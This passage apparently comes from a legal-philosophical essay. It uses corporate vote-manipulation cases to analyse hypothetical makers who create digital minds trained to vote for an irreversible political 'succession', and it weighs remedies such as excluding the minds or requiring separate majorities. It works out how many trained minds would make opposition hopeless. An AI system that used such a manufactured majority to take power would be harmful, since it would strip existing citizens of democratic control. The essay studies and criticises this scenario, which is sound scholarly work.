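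UIP had similarly promised shares to Peter Bonnell. Coster objected that her late husband's support for the plan was irrelevant, since directors owe loyalty to current shareholders. Seitz replied that the trial judge had treated the husband's wishes as only one of several considerations. The promise in Case C carries more weight because the maker gave it to the minds themselves, and they have no life until the maker keeps it.

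### Whether the response went too far

A share has no interests, so issuing it does the share no good, but a mind can have a good life. The maker in Case A could therefore argue that it created half a million happy individuals and that this benefit justifies a great deal of political disruption.

But the minds could have had equally good lives if the maker had created them a month later, without any training about succession. The timing and the training added only votes, so neither was necessary for the benefit. Bostrom and Shulman also say we should prefer to create minds whose combined preferences do not strongly conflict with those of the existing population, especially if the new minds will have great power. The maker in Case A sought out such a conflict.

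Whether Case A is preclusive depends on how many minds the maker creates. Before the new minds arrived, opponents could block succession with half of the million votes. Now they need 750,000 of 1.5 million, all from existing voters, because no new mind will join them. They already have 700,000, so they must win over 50,000 of the 300,000 existing supporters, or one in six. That is hard but perhaps realistic. If the maker had created more than a million minds, opponents would have lost even with every existing voter on their side.

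A court could therefore condemn Case A even if it found that the opponents still had a chance, because the maker had an improper aim and no need to act as it did. As the smaller version shows, a rule against only preclusive measures would be too weak, because it would let a maker raise the share of existing voters the opponents need from half to three quarters.

#### How Case C compares with Coster

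The restarted minds in Case C hold the deciding votes between two groups that existed before them, as Bonnell did at UIP. Succession passes only if more than 450,000 of the 500,000 restarted minds support it, so the opponents can block it by winning one in ten. Marion Coster could also have won in theory, since she could elect directors if either of the other two owners joined her.

But Bonnell's freedom may have meant little, since he already worked closely with Schwat. The same doubt could arise about the stored minds. Suppose the maker has run test copies of them and knows that about 95 per cent will support succession. It would then expect 775,000 votes out of 1.5 million, or 51.7 per cent, even though the minds, like Bonnell, would be free to vote against.

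The maker would then have to explain why it restarted them before the vote. If the promise had no fixed date, the maker could probably have waited a few weeks to keep it. A stored mind that is not running presumably has no experiences, so the delay would not make it suffer. The UIP board's explanation had a similar weakness, since Bonnell had already waited years for his shares.

Postponing the restart could also be manipulation. A maker that opposed succession might keep the minds in storage until after the vote so that they couldn't take part. The fairest course is to keep to a date that the maker chose on a clear day, before any contest over succession arose. If it promised to restart the minds in a particular month, it should do so whichever side they are likely to help. If it never set a date, an independent election authority could choose one. Rave supports this kind of solution in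 *Institutional Competence in Fiduciary Government*, arguing that courts can defer to neutral decision-makers on political matters as they defer to disinterested directors on business ones. Critics of his proposals doubted that judges could avoid deciding what a healthy democracy looks like, and a similar problem arises here because someone would have to decide who counts as neutral between humans and digital minds.

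### When existing voters shut new minds out

In Case D, the existing voters have good reason to fear that someone will manufacture a majority, as the maker in Case A did. But they aim to stop succession from ever passing, even if most of a future electorate honestly wants it. They entrench their own control by excluding people who might vote for a change, much as directors do by adding friendly voters.

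Unlike directors, shareholders can usually vote in their own interest, and nobody expects citizens to vote as trustees for the other side. But Rave (2016) points out that corporate law requires a majority of shareholders to consider the minority's interests when they vote, although they need not put those interests ahead of their own. He uses this duty to explain US Supreme Court decisions on ballot initiatives that took away legal protections from minority groups. A popular vote to exclude digital minds could likewise deserve closer review, because the excluded minds have no vote to defend themselves with.

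#### A ban on creating minds

If the voters ban new minds before anyone has created them, no mind exists to complain of being shut out. The 300,000 supporters of succession keep their votes and can still campaign. To win, they must persuade just over 200,000 of the 700,000 opponents, or about 29 per cent. The ban stops them from winning by creating allies, but it is hard to see why they were entitled to do that.

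The ban may still be too broad. To solve a voting problem, it would prevent people from creating minds that could have good lives and do useful work. An annual limit, or a waiting period before new minds vote, would deal with much of the danger while still letting people create such minds.

It also matters whether later voters can repeal the ban. A repealable ban settles the question only for now, but a permanent one would bind later majorities, as Quickturn's directors tried to bind their successors for just six months. Bostrom and Shulman's advice against early permanent choices also counts against a permanent ban, although succession would probably be much harder to undo.

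#### Denying the vote to minds that exist

Suppose that the 600,000 workers from Case B already exist and the voters exclude them from the vote. Succession then receives 30 per cent of the vote instead of 50.6. Excluding the workers decides the result, as creating them did, but it also leaves them subject to laws they have no say in. Fox-Decent and Criddle hold that a state owes a fiduciary duty to noncitizens under its power as well as to citizens, so the state would still owe the workers that duty even though they can't vote.

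Someone might defend the exclusion on the grounds that communities are entitled to favour their own members. States already spend much more on poor citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom take this argument seriously but point out that digital minds could become members too. People may have closer ties to an AI that advises them or works beside them than to a human stranger on the other side of the world. They also note that people once defended racial supremacy in ways similar to how some would defend privileging humans over equally capable minds.

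The membership argument is therefore weak against the workers in Case B, who have spent years in the community. It is stronger against minds that a maker switched on a few weeks ago, although their ties would grow if they stayed.

Existing voters may fear more than succession, because ordinary democratic principles would let a large digital majority control taxes, welfare payments and property, as Shulman and Bostrom observe. Guaranteeing humans certain rights and resources before the digital minds become a majority would be a narrower response than denying the minds any vote. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with the protection that societies give to minorities who are expensive to support, such as elderly people, disabled people and the British royal family.

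A guarantee helps only if the later majority respects it. Bostrom and Shulman think AI systems built to enforce treaties and constitutions could make them extremely stable. The same technology could preserve tyranny just as well, so voters would have to choose carefully what to make permanent.

### What a court could do about minds that already exist

A judge can cancel shares that a board issued improperly, but cancelling the minds in Case A would mean killing half a million individuals for something their maker did. Courts are reluctant to take shares from a buyer who knew nothing of the board's purpose. The minds are even less responsible than that buyer, because nobody could have asked them whether they wanted to exist on these terms.

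Storing the digital minds until after the vote would be less drastic, since someone could restart them later. But the only point of storing them would be to keep them from voting. A court could achieve that by not counting their votes, which would let them carry on with their lives.

A court might instead order the maker to remove the minds' trained support for succession. That would replace one person's control over their opinions with another's. Bostrom and Shulman suggest, as one safeguard against harmful changes to a mind, letting an earlier saved version of it approve or veto changes. In Case A there may be no earlier version, or only an unfinished one that was not yet the same individual. It would be better to give the minds information, contact with people who disagree and time to think, and let them change their own views.

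#### Leaving them out of one vote

The most promising remedy is to exclude the new minds from this vote only. Only the million existing voters would then be counted, and succession would fail with 30 per cent of the vote. Buckley did much the same in *Hogg v Cramphorn*, where the trustees could not take part in the vote on their new shares.

But the minds have an equal moral claim to take part, and the decision affects them at least as much as anyone else. One answer is that a cut-off date need not imply that the people it excludes matter less. Companies set a record date before each meeting, and only those who hold shares on that date can vote. Countries close their electoral registers before polling day, and a citizen who turns eighteen the day after an election has equal status despite missing the vote. A cut-off would be consistent with equal status if it applied to humans and digital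 minds alike and officials set it before they knew whom it would help.

The cut-off date must also be fairly recent. Seitz cites the *MONY Group* case (2004), in which directors feared that a merger would fail largely because the record date was too old. When a record date is old, some people who have sold their shares can still vote, while the buyers cannot. An old cut-off for a vote on succession would similarly exclude many settled members of the community. In Case A, leaving out the minds would exclude voters a few weeks old, but the same remedy in Case B would exclude workers who had lived under the country's laws for years.

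The permanence of succession is another reason to exclude the new minds from the vote on it. If the vote fails without them, they can take part in the next one, but if it passes because a maker improperly added votes, the existing voters may lose control for good. This reasoning would not justify excluding the minds from ordinary elections, or from a vote on whether to delete them or abolish their rights, where a mistake could be permanent for them.

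#### The next vote

The remedy has a serious gap, because it may delay succession by only a year. If the country holds a second vote the following year and lets the new minds take part, all 500,000 may support succession, which would then pass with 53.3 per cent.

A longer wait might help if the minds' opinions changed as they gained experience. Only one in ten would have to change sides for succession to fail, because it would then have exactly half of the 1.5 million votes, or 750,000. But thoroughly trained minds might never change, and a government could not keep postponing their vote without turning the temporary remedy into Case D.

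The country could instead require separate majorities among the existing voters and the new minds. The minds would vote, but succession would still fail, because only 30 per cent of the existing voters support it. Neither group could decide the other's future alone. Delaware's 2025 statute has a related safeguard, requiring disinterested shareholders to approve some deals with a controlling shareholder. Under separate majorities, though, a majority of one group could block succession indefinitely, even after the other group had become far larger. An expiry date would limit this, but a patient maker would then know how long to wait for the requirement to lapse.

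#### Acting against the maker

It would be fairer to penalise the maker than the minds. A court could annul the result, forbid the maker to create more minds and order it to pay for the upkeep of the existing ones. Bostrom and Shulman point out that punishing individuals may not deter minds that are willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, so the law may have to penalise their creators instead. But a maker that expects to help decide the whole future may think even an enormous fine worth paying, and after succession there may be no court left to enforce it.

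A court can do the most before the minds exist. At that point, it can order the maker to wait until after the vote, or to leave succession out of the training, without taking anything from anyone already alive. Once a maker has switched on half a million voters, every remedy that protects the existing electorate takes something from the new minds.
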